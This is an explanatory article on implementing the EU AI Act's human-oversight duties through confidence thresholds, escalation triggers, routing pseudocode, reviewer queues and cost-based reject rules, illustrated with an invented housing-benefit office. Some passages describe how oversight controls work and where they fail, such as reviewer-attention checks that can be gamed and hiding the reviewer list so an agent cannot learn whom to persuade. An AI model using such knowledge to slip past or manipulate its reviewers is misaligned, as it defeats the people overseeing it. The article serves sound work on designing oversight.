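# Turning a human-oversight requirement into confidence thresholds, escalation rules and tests

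## What does a human-oversight requirement ask for?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system while it is in use and can step in when something goes wrong. Lawmakers usually require it for systems whose mistakes can deprive someone of a job, a loan or a correct diagnosis. The best-known such requirement is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 14 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives examples including CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

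The duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A software company that builds a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and an employer that runs job applications through the tool is a deployer. The Act does not describe how to build oversight.

The CV-sorting tool can illustrate the terms engineers use for human oversight. Suppose the tool marks each application "reject" or "shortlist" and gives a confidence score, which estimates how likely the mark is to be correct. The employer sets a threshold, say 0.9. Applications that score 0.9 or more go through automatically, and the rest wait for a recruiter. Escalation means passing a case to a person and holding the automatic process until that person answers. The person, here the recruiter, is the reviewer. An override is a human decision that replaces, reverses or blocks the system's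 output and takes effect. If the recruiter changes a "reject" to a "shortlist", that counts as an override only if the applicant ends up on the shortlist, because an organisation can collect its reviewers' objections and act on none of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A recruiter shows it by reading ten years of relevant experience on a CV and leaving the "reject" in place because the software chose it.

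Only two of these terms, "override" and "automation bias", appear in Article 14. Scores, thresholds and escalation are one possible way to meet the article's requirements, but how fully they do so is an open question.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after amendments to the Act that did not change this article.

Paragraph 1 requires a high-risk system to be designed, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. A check before launch is therefore not enough on its own. The paragraph requires that oversight be possible, but whether anyone actually oversees the system depends on the deployer.

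Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. A confidence score is an awkward fit for this aim because it estimates the chance that an output is wrong, not how much harm the error would do. A 2% chance of wrongly clearing a brain scan may deserve a person's attention more than a 30% chance of misfiling an invoice.

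Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in an automatic hold on low-confidence applications, and the deployer could limit each recruiter to forty held applications a day.

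Paragraph 4 is the core. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) They can properly understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A reviewer who sees only escalated cases is badly placed to do this, since the cases that went through automatically are out of view.
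- (b) They can remain aware of automation bias, in particular where the system gives information or recommendations to a human decision-maker.
- (c) They can correctly interpret the output, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist. Where a reviewer sees a confidence score, the score itself needs interpreting. Someone who reads 0.7 as "probably fine" and someone who reads it as "wrong three times in ten" will treat the same case differently.
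- (d) They can decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) They can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Point (e) concerns the whole system, while point (d) concerns a single output. Which state is safe depends on what the system does. If the CV-sorting tool stops, applications can pile up until Monday, but if a tool that ranks emergency scans by urgency stops, somebody has to take over the ranking at once because a frozen queue is not safe.

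Point (d) is the hardest to reconcile with a threshold. On a lenient reading, the recruiter only needs to be able to open any application, including one that the tool rejected at 0.97, and change the result. On a stricter reading, a person cannot decide anything about a situation they never hear of, and the threshold fixes in advance which situations they hear of. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives providers some room to argue for the lenient reading, at least where little is at stake. No court has had to choose between the two readings, because the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

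Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The minimum of two people is the only number in Article 14. Where the rule applies, the deployer cannot use confidence scores to decide which matches get this check, because a match at 0.99 needs confirmation by two people just as a match at 0.6 does. A threshold can still determine which matches the system reports.

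### The deployer's share

A provider can build a good override button but may have no say in who uses it. Article 26(2) therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A junior recruiter who needs a manager's signature for every reversal lacks that authority, even if trained. Deployers must also suspend the use of a system if risks or malfunctions arise, as VDE, the German electrical engineering association, notes in its summary of the article.

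Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a mismatch in this division of labour. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but any such bias occurs among the deployer's staff, whom the provider has never met. Its causes are technical, psychological, social and normative, and they interact. The deployer controls much of the reviewer's working day apart from the interface, which the provider controls.

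Laux and Ruschemeier also find the clause odd. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names only automation bias, although overseers are probably subject to others. A well-known example is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice, which would lead a reviewer to overturn correct outputs. The legislative history does not explain the choice. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already included automation bias. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament cited experiments on automation bias and wanted training and "safety by design" to overcome it. The final text requires only that overseers be enabled to remain aware of it.

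An awareness requirement is weak and hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer over-relied on the system, an authority would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. Two competent recruiters, for example, may disagree about the same CV even without software. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, and propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on it. The section "Do reviewers catch the errors they are sent?" covers the evidence on how often reviewers accept wrong outputs.

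### Words without a measure

Articles 14 and 26 contain few terms that a test could check. The table lists the main terms and the decisions each leaves to the provider or the deployer.

| Wording | Where | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "effectively overseen" | 14(1) | Which harms or errors oversight should reduce, by how much, and compared with what |
| "commensurate with the risks" | 14(3) | How to rank risks, and how much more oversight a higher rank requires |
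| "as appropriate and proportionate" | 14(4) | When a system may offer less than all five abilities |
| "properly understand" | 14(4)(a) | What an overseer must know, and how to find out whether they know it |
| "remain aware" | 14(4)(b) | Whether a training slide is enough or behaviour has to change |
| "necessary" competence, training and authority | 26(2) | Which qualifications the role needs, and which decisions the overseer may take alone |

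This vagueness is defensible, because one article has to cover both surgical robots and exam marking, and a number that suited the first would not suit the second. But it also means that two providers can read the same words, build very different things and both believe that they comply. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the Act leaves important normative decisions to developers and users, and they doubt that technical standards will settle all of them. Choosing a threshold is one of these decisions. An employer that lowers its cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 has decided that more applicants will get an answer that no person has looked at, and Article 14 provides no basis for judging either number right or wrong.

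### Three meanings of "effective"

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity whose goal is to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Oversight consists of monitoring the system's operation and output against a benchmark, such as a performance limit or a legal standard, and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. To intervene, people must understand that action is needed and have enough control to take it. Oversight is effective to the degree that it makes harms less likely and less severe.

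On this account oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the one before.

Handover means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Escalation by threshold is a form of handover that uses a low confidence score as a proxy for that limit. The person needs to know enough about the situation to take over safely, which is hard if the case arrives with only a score and no context.

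Error detection means a person identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it. Success depends on whether anyone could detect the errors, whether this overseer can, and whether the available intervention works. If the CV-sorting tool rejects a strong candidate with a score of 0.96, there is no handover, and somebody has to find the mistake among the applications the tool handled on its own.

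Synergy means that people rely on the system where it is right and intervene where it is wrong, well enough that the two together do better than either alone. This standard also counts the harm reviewers do. If a recruiter overturns ten rejections and six of them were correct, the recruiter has intervened but made the shortlist worse.

An employer that sends 12% of applications to a recruiter has shown, at most, that handovers happen, which is not enough to claim effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

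They also separate layers of oversight that work at different speeds. Their example is a hospital tool that estimates the probability of bleeding in the brain from each head scan. A radiologist who corrects one patient's report works in real time. A developer who follows the tool's performance over many patients and eventually retrains it works at the systemic level, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Setting or moving a threshold belongs at the systemic level, because it changes how every later case is handled. A reviewer may have full power over the cases in the queue without influencing which cases enter it.

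### Real and token involvement in data-protection law

European data-protection law has dealt for longer with a related problem, which is that a human may sign whatever the computer proposes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

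Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the word "solely". Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by having someone routinely apply the machine's results with no actual influence on them.

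The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to tell her.

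The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, advises in its AI guidance that reviewers should actively weigh the system's recommendation and be able to go against it.

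These tests apply differently above and below a confidence threshold. Applications above it get no human involvement, so the deployer needs one of the exceptions for each application where the decision significantly affects the person. The GDPR's recitals give online recruiting without human intervention as an example of such a decision. For applications below the threshold, the test is whether the recruiter really decides. SCHUFA makes that harder to show if the recruiter sees the tool's output first and seldom departs from it. But a low override rate alone is weak evidence that the recruiter isn't deciding, because the tool may be right most of the time.

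Data-protection law concerns how a particular decision was made, whereas Article 14 concerns what the system's design makes possible. A deployer could buy a tool that satisfies Article 14 and still make every decision solely by automated means.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

The high-risk rules, including Articles 14 and 26, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation (Annex I). The recitals give late technical standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. More than 110 EU-based companies were among those that had lobbied for a two-year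 pause, according to Duball (2026) in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

The Commission's guidance is incomplete. In May 2026 it published draft guidelines that cover only how to tell whether a system is high-risk, with comments open until 23 June. Under the draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer, because human involvement does not change the system's intended purpose and area of use, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. Guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems must do are to follow, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Commission had planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements for 2026 but does not appear to have issued them by early December.

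A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records delays in producing these standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. On 27 November the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, called for more openness about the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

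The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published the English version on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market and is not specific to any sector, according to the scope statement in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The full text is for sale, and the free contents page lists the topics but not the requirements.

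Even so, the headings on DIN's contents page are closer to engineering requirements than anything in Article 14. The part on risk management lists the reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The three categories of oversight measures are retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Escalation by threshold seems to belong under alert-triggered intervention. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which Article 14 covers together in half a sentence, each have their own functional requirements, as does the transition to a safe state. Headings on remote biometric identification cover technically preventing unreviewed outputs and keeping the reviewers independent of each other.

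The draft also has a heading on testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the awareness that the Act requires. The material on testing fills less than a page, since the next topic also starts on page 21. It is unclear from the headings alone whether the draft contains any numbers, such as a maximum reaction time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Comments from the enquiry may still change the text, and it creates no presumption of compliance until a final version is listed in the Official Journal. Teams building high-risk systems now have to choose their own thresholds and escalation rules and defend them later.

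## How do teams turn the requirement into a control flow?

A control flow is the order in which software carries out its steps, including the points where it stops and waits for someone. To turn Article 14 into one, a team must list the possible harms, choose the points where a person can step in, and define the triggers that send a case to that person. The team must also decide how to hold the case, who receives it, what they see, how long they have, and what happens if they don't answer. The software must then apply the person's decision and log it.

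In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 housing-benefit claims a day. A model reads each claim, proposes to award or refuse the benefit, and gives a confidence score. Benefits officers act as reviewers. To keep the example simple, the model judges only entitlement, and ordinary software calculates the amount. Annex III of the Act covers systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, so this system would be high-risk.

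### Harms and places to step in

A family whose claim is wrongly refused can lose its home. Wrongly awarding a claim creates a debt that the office may try to recover a year later, after the family has spent the money on rent. Human review causes delay, which also does harm because rent falls due while a claim waits. A team that counts every error equally will miss these differences, so it should list the harms before setting any threshold.

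Lawyers and engineers have to draw up that list together. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for recruitment software, developed with a bank's AI developers and compliance staff. The toolkit turns Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into a checklist of requirements, with guiding questions that help a provider collect evidence of compliance and think critically about the design.

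The recruitment pipeline that Punzi and colleagues examine also shows why it matters where people intervene. Software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores how well each applicant fits the job, and ranks the applicants into a shortlist. HR staff then make the final decision. If the software misses a qualification while reading a CV, the recruiter sees only the applicant's low ranking.

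The benefits office has the same problem. If its scanner reads a monthly income of €900 as €9,000, the model will propose a refusal with high confidence, because a refusal would be correct for an income of €9,000. An officer could catch this by checking the extracted figures before the model runs. Escalation by threshold comes later, between the model's proposal and the decision letter. An officer can also hear an appeal after the letter is sent. Appeals take little work for the office because it reviews only the cases where someone complains, but the claimant has to find the error.

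### What sends a claim to an officer

The most common approach is to escalate cases with low confidence scores. *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical social media platform. If the model is confident enough that a post breaks the rules, the platform removes it automatically, without human review. Otherwise a moderator reviews the post, and a second moderator must check any decision to remove it. Removing posts without human review is reasonable only if the model is rarely wrong when its confidence is high.

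Fixed rules escalate cases based on what is at stake or whether anyone could undo the action, regardless of the score. The benefits office could escalate every refusal to a household that has received an eviction notice. Besanson (2026) goes further in *SARC*, a proposed architecture for building legal obligations into AI agents, and suggests escalating denials generally where a system controls access to essential services. This broader rule protects claimants better but takes more of officers' time. If the model proposes 3,000 refusals a day, officers have to read 3,000 claims, even if most are obvious.

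A model can also give a high score to a claim unlike any it has learned from, such as a claim from a family living on a houseboat or on a form that the office introduced last week. A separate check can measure how far each claim lies from past claims and escalate the distant ones. This check needs its own threshold, and which claims count as distant depends on the features the team measures.

Teams can also run two models and escalate when they disagree. The models' agreement is weak reassurance if both learned from the same past decisions, because they will have picked up the same mistakes. Besanson is also wary of using one language model to check another while an agent is working, since this adds a second slow step and the checker's answer may vary from run to run. Speed matters less for housing benefit, where a claim can wait another minute.

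Random sampling sends officers a fixed share of claims, regardless of any model's output or any rule. A 1% sample is about 100 claims a day. It catches few errors. If 2% of all results are wrong, the sample will contain about two of the day's 200 mistakes. But it doesn't rely on anyone correctly guessing where the mistakes are, and it regularly shows officers claims that would otherwise have gone through automatically.

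Finally, the claimant can ask for a person. Claimants often know things that the form had no box for, such as that the "lodger" is a son home from university. This trigger works only if people know about it and can use it, and someone losing their home may not read the notice that explains it. Some requests will arrive after the decision letter, so the software must also be able to reopen a claim.

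The office's routing logic could look like this:

```
proposal, score = model(claim)                      # "award" or "refuse"
if score < 0.90:                                    flag("low confidence")
if proposal == "refuse" and claim.eviction_notice:  flag("high stakes")
if unlike_past_claims(claim):                       flag("unfamiliar")
if second_model(claim) != proposal:                 flag("models disagree")
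if random() < 0.01:                                 flag("random sample")
if claim.asked_for_person:                          flag("claimant's request")
if no flags:  result = proposal
else:         hold(claim)
              result = ask(officer, then team_leader, 2 days each)
              if no answer: result = "interim payment, keep holding"
apply(result)
log(claim, proposal, score, flags, result)
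```

One flag is enough to hold a claim, but the software checks every trigger and logs every flag. The office can then count what each trigger contributes, and drop the second model if it never finds anything the other checks miss. The log also records the model's proposal separately from the final result, so the office can tell later how often officers changed the proposal.

The 0.90 threshold is a placeholder until the office has evidence for a cut-off. The threshold, the 1% and the two days are all policy choices. Besanson recommends that every condition, threshold and response have an owner, an approval record, an effective date and a change history, with sign-off from legal, compliance and engineering staff. Without these records and sign-offs, a developer could change 0.90 to 0.85 without anyone else noticing.

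### Writing Article 14 as a condition

Besanson also works through a complete translation of Article 14 for an AI agent that places purchase orders. The translation starts with the text of the article, including the ability to override an output "in any particular situation". The organisation then decides what this means for purchasing. In the example, orders of at least €50,000 wait for a procurement manager, who has 600 seconds to approve, deny or change them. If the manager doesn't respond in time, the software denies the order.

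That reading becomes a condition with a yes-or-no answer, which the software checks before the agent acts:

```
escalate if tool == "create purchase order" and amount >= 50000
```

The software stores the condition with its legal source, its type, the point where the check happens and the required response. Hard rules block an action, soft rules add a penalty to it, and escalation rules like this one send it to a person. If the manager changes the order, the software checks the new version before placing it, so the manager can't accidentally approve an order that a hard rule forbids.

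This lets an auditor check the result mechanically. Besanson supplies a program that compares the log with the written rules and reports any order that skipped a check, without access to the model. In a simulated procurement task, repeated with 50 random seeds, no action broke a hard rule as long as the conditions were exact. The simulation was meant to test the mechanism, not to predict how a real purchasing department would perform.

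A clean log shows only that the software followed the rules as written. Besanson says that turning a statute into a working rule requires legal interpretation, which lawyers contest, and that a system can keep perfect records against a legally wrong specification. The example narrows "any particular situation" to "orders of at least €50,000". An order for €49,000 from a fraudulent supplier therefore goes through, as do two orders for €30,000 each, unless another rule stops them.

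The deadline creates a further problem, because managers may be busy. Besanson treats the escalations as a queue and uses a standard formula for the average wait:

average wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Here λ is the number of orders that arrive per hour, c is the number of managers, μ is the number of orders each manager can decide per hour, and P is the probability that every manager is busy when a new order arrives. Suppose three managers can each decide 12 orders an hour. If 30 orders arrive per hour, the average wait is about 7 minutes, which is within the ten-minute limit, but if 34 arrive, it is about 27 minutes.

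Besanson calls escalation ineffective if the average wait exceeds the time in which the organisation could still undo the action. This test is too lenient. With 30 arrivals an hour, the average wait is within the limit, but the same queueing model implies that about a quarter of orders would wait more than ten minutes before a manager opened them. The true share would be somewhat lower, because the formula ignores that orders leave the queue when they time out. Still, a team should look at the longest waits as well as the average.

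### What happens while a case waits

Implementing the line `ask(officer, then team_leader, 2 days each)` takes a good deal of design work. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) provides a useful list of the questions to settle. It proposes a protocol for pausing an AI agent until a person decides.

Sato's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It has not been adopted as a standard. The IETF's status page for the June 2026 version lists it as an individual document outside the official publication streams. The September version expires in March 2027. Its abstract presents the mechanism as the technical specification for the oversight that Article 14 requires, but Article 14 doesn't call for any particular protocol.

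Under Sato's rules, the agent can read data and make plans during a pause, but the software rejects every attempt to change the item under review. In the benefits office, for example, no other program could close a claim as "inactive" while it sits in an officer's queue.

Teams also have to specify who answers and what happens if that person is unreachable. Sato requires an ordered list of people. Each gets at least 60 seconds to answer, and when one person's time runs out, the software must notify the next within 30 seconds. A reviewer who needs longer can defer once. The agent never sees the list, so it can't learn whom it would need to persuade.

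Reviewers need enough information to decide, and the way the software presents it can push them towards an answer. The draft requires the request to state the action, the agent's goal and its confidence. When the reviewer has several options, the software lists them in random or alphabetical order and describes their consequences in neutral language. For example, it can say "This action will delete the booking record" but can't add "unfortunately". The software may still mark one option as recommended, which probably steers people more than the order does.

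Teams also need to decide what a reviewer's decision can change. In this design, reviewers can approve an action, approve it with constraints, redirect the agent to a different action, end the session or defer, and in some cases they can authorise more resources. Approval doesn't guarantee that the action happens, because the software then checks it against the organisation's policy rules and blocks it if they prohibit it. Reviewers therefore have more power to stop actions than to permit them. If the benefits office copied this design, clicking "award" on a claim that the eligibility rules reject would have no effect, so an officer couldn't override the rejection that way. There may be good legal reasons for this, since officers shouldn't hand out public money unlawfully, but both the office and its officers should know which rules officers can overrule.

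The default on no response is what the system does if nobody answers in time. Sato allows four defaults when one reviewer's time runs out: ask the next person, suspend the case, end the session, or approve automatically. The organisation has to choose in advance, and it can't choose automatic approval for actions it has classed as high-value. If nobody on the list answers, the software must suspend the case or end the session.

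Besanson argues that the default must always be denial, because a system that goes ahead whenever reviewers are unavailable has no oversight once the queue is full. This is convincing for purchase orders, where someone can usually resubmit a blocked order. It works less well for housing benefit. Blocking the model's proposed refusal spares the claimant a wrong decision, but the rent still goes unpaid, as it does if the claim is suspended. The pseudocode therefore makes an interim payment. The office will pay some people who turn out not to be entitled, but managers will have a reason to staff the queue because slow review will cost both the office and the claimant money.

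Sato also tries to detect reviewers who have stopped paying attention. The software calculates a readiness score between 0 and 1 from behaviour such as falling response times, long runs of identical decisions and hours worked. If the score drops below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in a row in under ten seconds each, the software stops accepting approvals from that person for a set period, by default 30 minutes. These signals are crude, because an officer who has correctly confirmed ten simple refusals looks much like one who has stopped reading, and anyone who knows the ten-second limit can avoid triggering it by waiting slightly longer before clicking.

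### What each artefact leaves out

By this stage the team has a concrete item for each of the five abilities in Article 14(4), but each item covers only part of the ability. The table shows what the benefits office might build.

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the office builds | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | A manual, and a dashboard of daily totals and sampled errors | Small groups: a fault that hits fifteen claimants a day hardly moves an average over 10,000 |
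| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A training course with a completion record | Whether officers behave any differently afterwards |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The score and the flags, next to the claim | Why the model proposed a refusal |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse an output | A "change result" button on held claims | Power over claims that went through automatically, and any trace of how the officer decided |
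| (e) Stop the system | A switch that puts every new claim on hold | A safe state, unless the office can process 10,000 claims a day by hand or pay people while they wait |

The biggest loss is probably the officer's judgement under point (d). When an officer clicks "confirm refusal", the log entry looks the same whether the officer compared the bank statements with the tenancy agreement or just wanted to clear the queue. An auditor can count these clicks, and a compliance report can describe each one as a human decision. Asking for written reasons helps a little, because inventing them takes effort. Sato makes reasons compulsory for ending a session and for approvals in medicine, aviation and nuclear power, but the software checks only that the reviewer filled in the field. The draft leaves the distinction between genuine and nominal oversight to a later document.

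Sato's table of AI Act articles shows how easily a team can overestimate what an artefact achieves. For awareness of automation bias, the table lists the six types of decision a reviewer can make and the record of the reviewer's reasons, but having six options doesn't make a reviewer aware of the bias. For the ability to override in any particular situation, it lists the pause and the power to end the session, but the pause begins only after a trigger has fired.

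The benefits office could recover some of what it loses under point (d) with fairly little effort by letting officers open any claim, flagged or not, and waiting a day before sending the automatic decisions. That might be enough on the lenient reading of Article 14, but in practice an officer with a full queue has little reason to search thousands of unflagged claims.

### What is known of practice

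There is little public evidence on how organisations build these control flows. Jorgensen and colleagues compiled the Fabric repository, which describes 20 AI systems in use in areas such as finance, healthcare and public services. They sent more than 80 invitations over five months and held interviews of about 45 minutes with people who build, deploy or maintain the systems. In each interview they drew the workflow with the practitioner, who later approved the written summary.

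They then sorted the 20 systems by what a person can do about the final output. In four, nobody could change it. Only four others used escalation like that in the pseudocode, where the system acts alone unless a check sends the case to a person. Five needed a person to accept or reject the output, and in the remaining seven a person used it as one input to their own work. Three of the four systems whose output nobody could change assessed health or care risks or handled mental health triage. All four were subject to regulation, the strictest kind of institutional control in the study, so regulation did not ensure that a person could change the output.

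One of the systems that could act alone handles insurance claims. It automatically denies a claim if the claim is simple and the model is highly confident that the insurer should deny it. All other claims go to an analyst, and customers can appeal afterwards. This is the reverse of Besanson's advice for essential services, because the confident denials are the ones that nobody reviews. The insurer set the threshold itself. Similarly, the developer of a tool that gives students feedback on quizzes chose its safety checks and their thresholds. Most of the practitioners in the study could not point to any guidelines on good AI governance.

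Jorgensen and colleagues recruited participants for Fabric through their own networks and could not verify what people told them, and organisations have an interest in sounding well governed. Fabric's twenty systems are too few to show how common any design is. The researchers also say that the repository cannot show whether the oversight works.

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) gives a closer view of a single project. Two engineers kept diaries while building a customer-support chatbot at a software company, and the researchers also interviewed eight AI experts, each with at least three years' experience. They coded the material and merged overlapping codes over several rounds, arriving at four themes: governance and authority, repeated refinement, practical constraints, and collaboration.

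The diaries and interviews suggest that oversight recurs throughout a project rather than happening at a single checkpoint. People negotiated authority based on expertise and how much they trusted the output, often going beyond their formal roles. Human evaluation took a lot of time, so teams used it selectively, particularly when automated metrics conflicted with practical experience. These findings come from self-reports from one chatbot project and eight interviews, and the study did not measure whether oversight prevented any errors.

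Even so, the chatbot's support staff could change its future answers as well as correct individual ones, which a flow like the benefits office's leaves out. The first version of the chatbot answered from the company's manuals, and its answers often differed from how support staff actually solved problems. The engineers rebuilt it around human-written procedures and gave support staff a web page where they could update topics and log questions the chatbot had failed to resolve. The benefits office's pseudocode has no step for updating the model, so it will keep proposing the same kind of refusal even after an officer has overturned it on forty claims.

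## How is a confidence threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

The benefits office holds every claim that scores below 0.90, but that number was a placeholder. The oldest way to find a better one is to weigh the harm of a mistake against the work of a review. It goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 derived the best rule for deciding when a machine that reads printed characters should guess at a smudged letter and when it should reject it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) works out how errors and rejections trade off under that rule.

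### The cost rule

The version for the benefits office needs four quantities:

- p is the model's confidence, read as the probability that its proposal is right.
- L is the cost of a wrong decision.
- r is the cost of a review.
- h is the reviewer's error rate.

If the office automates a claim, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it sends the claim to an officer, it pays r for the review and still expects to lose hL, because officers make mistakes too. Automation is at least as cheap when

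(1 − p)L ≤ r + hL

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the threshold:

p ≥ 1 − h − r/L

Suppose a wrong decision costs €500, a review costs €10 and officers get 4% of claims wrong. The threshold is then 1 − 0.04 − 10/500 = 0.94. Sending a claim to an officer has an expected cost of €30, which is the €10 review plus 4% of €500. Automating a claim that scores 0.90 has an expected cost of €50, so the claim goes to an officer. Automating a claim that scores 0.96 has an expected cost of €20, so the system decides it.

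Chow's original rule has one fixed cost for rejecting a case. Splitting that cost into r and hL brings out an awkward result. If officers really get 20% of claims wrong, the threshold falls to 0.78, so worse reviewers justify fewer escalations. A claim that scores 0.85 costs €75 to automate and €110 to review, and the office should automate it. But with good officers the same claim would have cost €30. The formula takes h as given and leaves out the option of training the officers or giving them more time. (The section "Do reviewers catch the errors they are sent?" covers measured error rates.)

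The rule also assumes that the office can put a price on harm. A single figure of €500 covers both a wrongly awarded benefit and a wrong refusal that causes a family to lose its home. The office could at least price the two kinds of error separately. If it sets the cost of a wrong refusal at €2,000, the threshold for refusals rises to 0.955.

An organisation that does not want to name a price has two alternatives. It can fix the highest acceptable error rate and automate as many cases as possible within it. Or it can fix the share of cases to automate, for example because it has a limited number of reviewers, and minimise the error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's: calculate the expected loss for each case and hold the cases where it exceeds a cut-off.

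A team that avoids putting a price on a wrong decision in this way still implies one through its threshold. With r = 10 and h = 0.04, the placeholder of 0.90 is right only if a wrong decision costs about €167. A team that chose 0.90 because it sounded cautious has accepted that figure, probably without discussing it.

The formula treats h as constant, but h probably varies with the threshold, because the threshold determines which cases officers receive. At 0.78 they would see only the claims with the lowest confidence scores, and an error rate measured on a broader mix may not apply to those claims.

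### Is a score of 0.94 really 94%?

The cost rule treats a score as a probability. Scores are calibrated when confidence matches accuracy, so about 90% of the claims that score 0.9 should be right. Similarly, it should rain on about 20% of the days with a forecast 20% chance of rain. If claims that score 0.94 are right only 88% of the time, automating one has an expected cost of €60, twice the cost of reviewing it.

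To check calibration, the office needs a sample of claims for which it has established the right answer. It sorts them into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of correct proposals. A plot of this comparison is a reliability diagram. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

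ECE = sum over bins of (share of claims in the bin) × |share correct − average score|

Suppose the office checks 1,000 claims:

| Claims in the bin | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. This average is small because most of the claims are in the top bin, where the model does well. The cost rule, however, depends mainly on how accurate the probabilities are near the cut-off. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the cut-off a case falls on. With a threshold of 0.94, it makes no difference whether a claim's true probability is 0.96 or 0.99.

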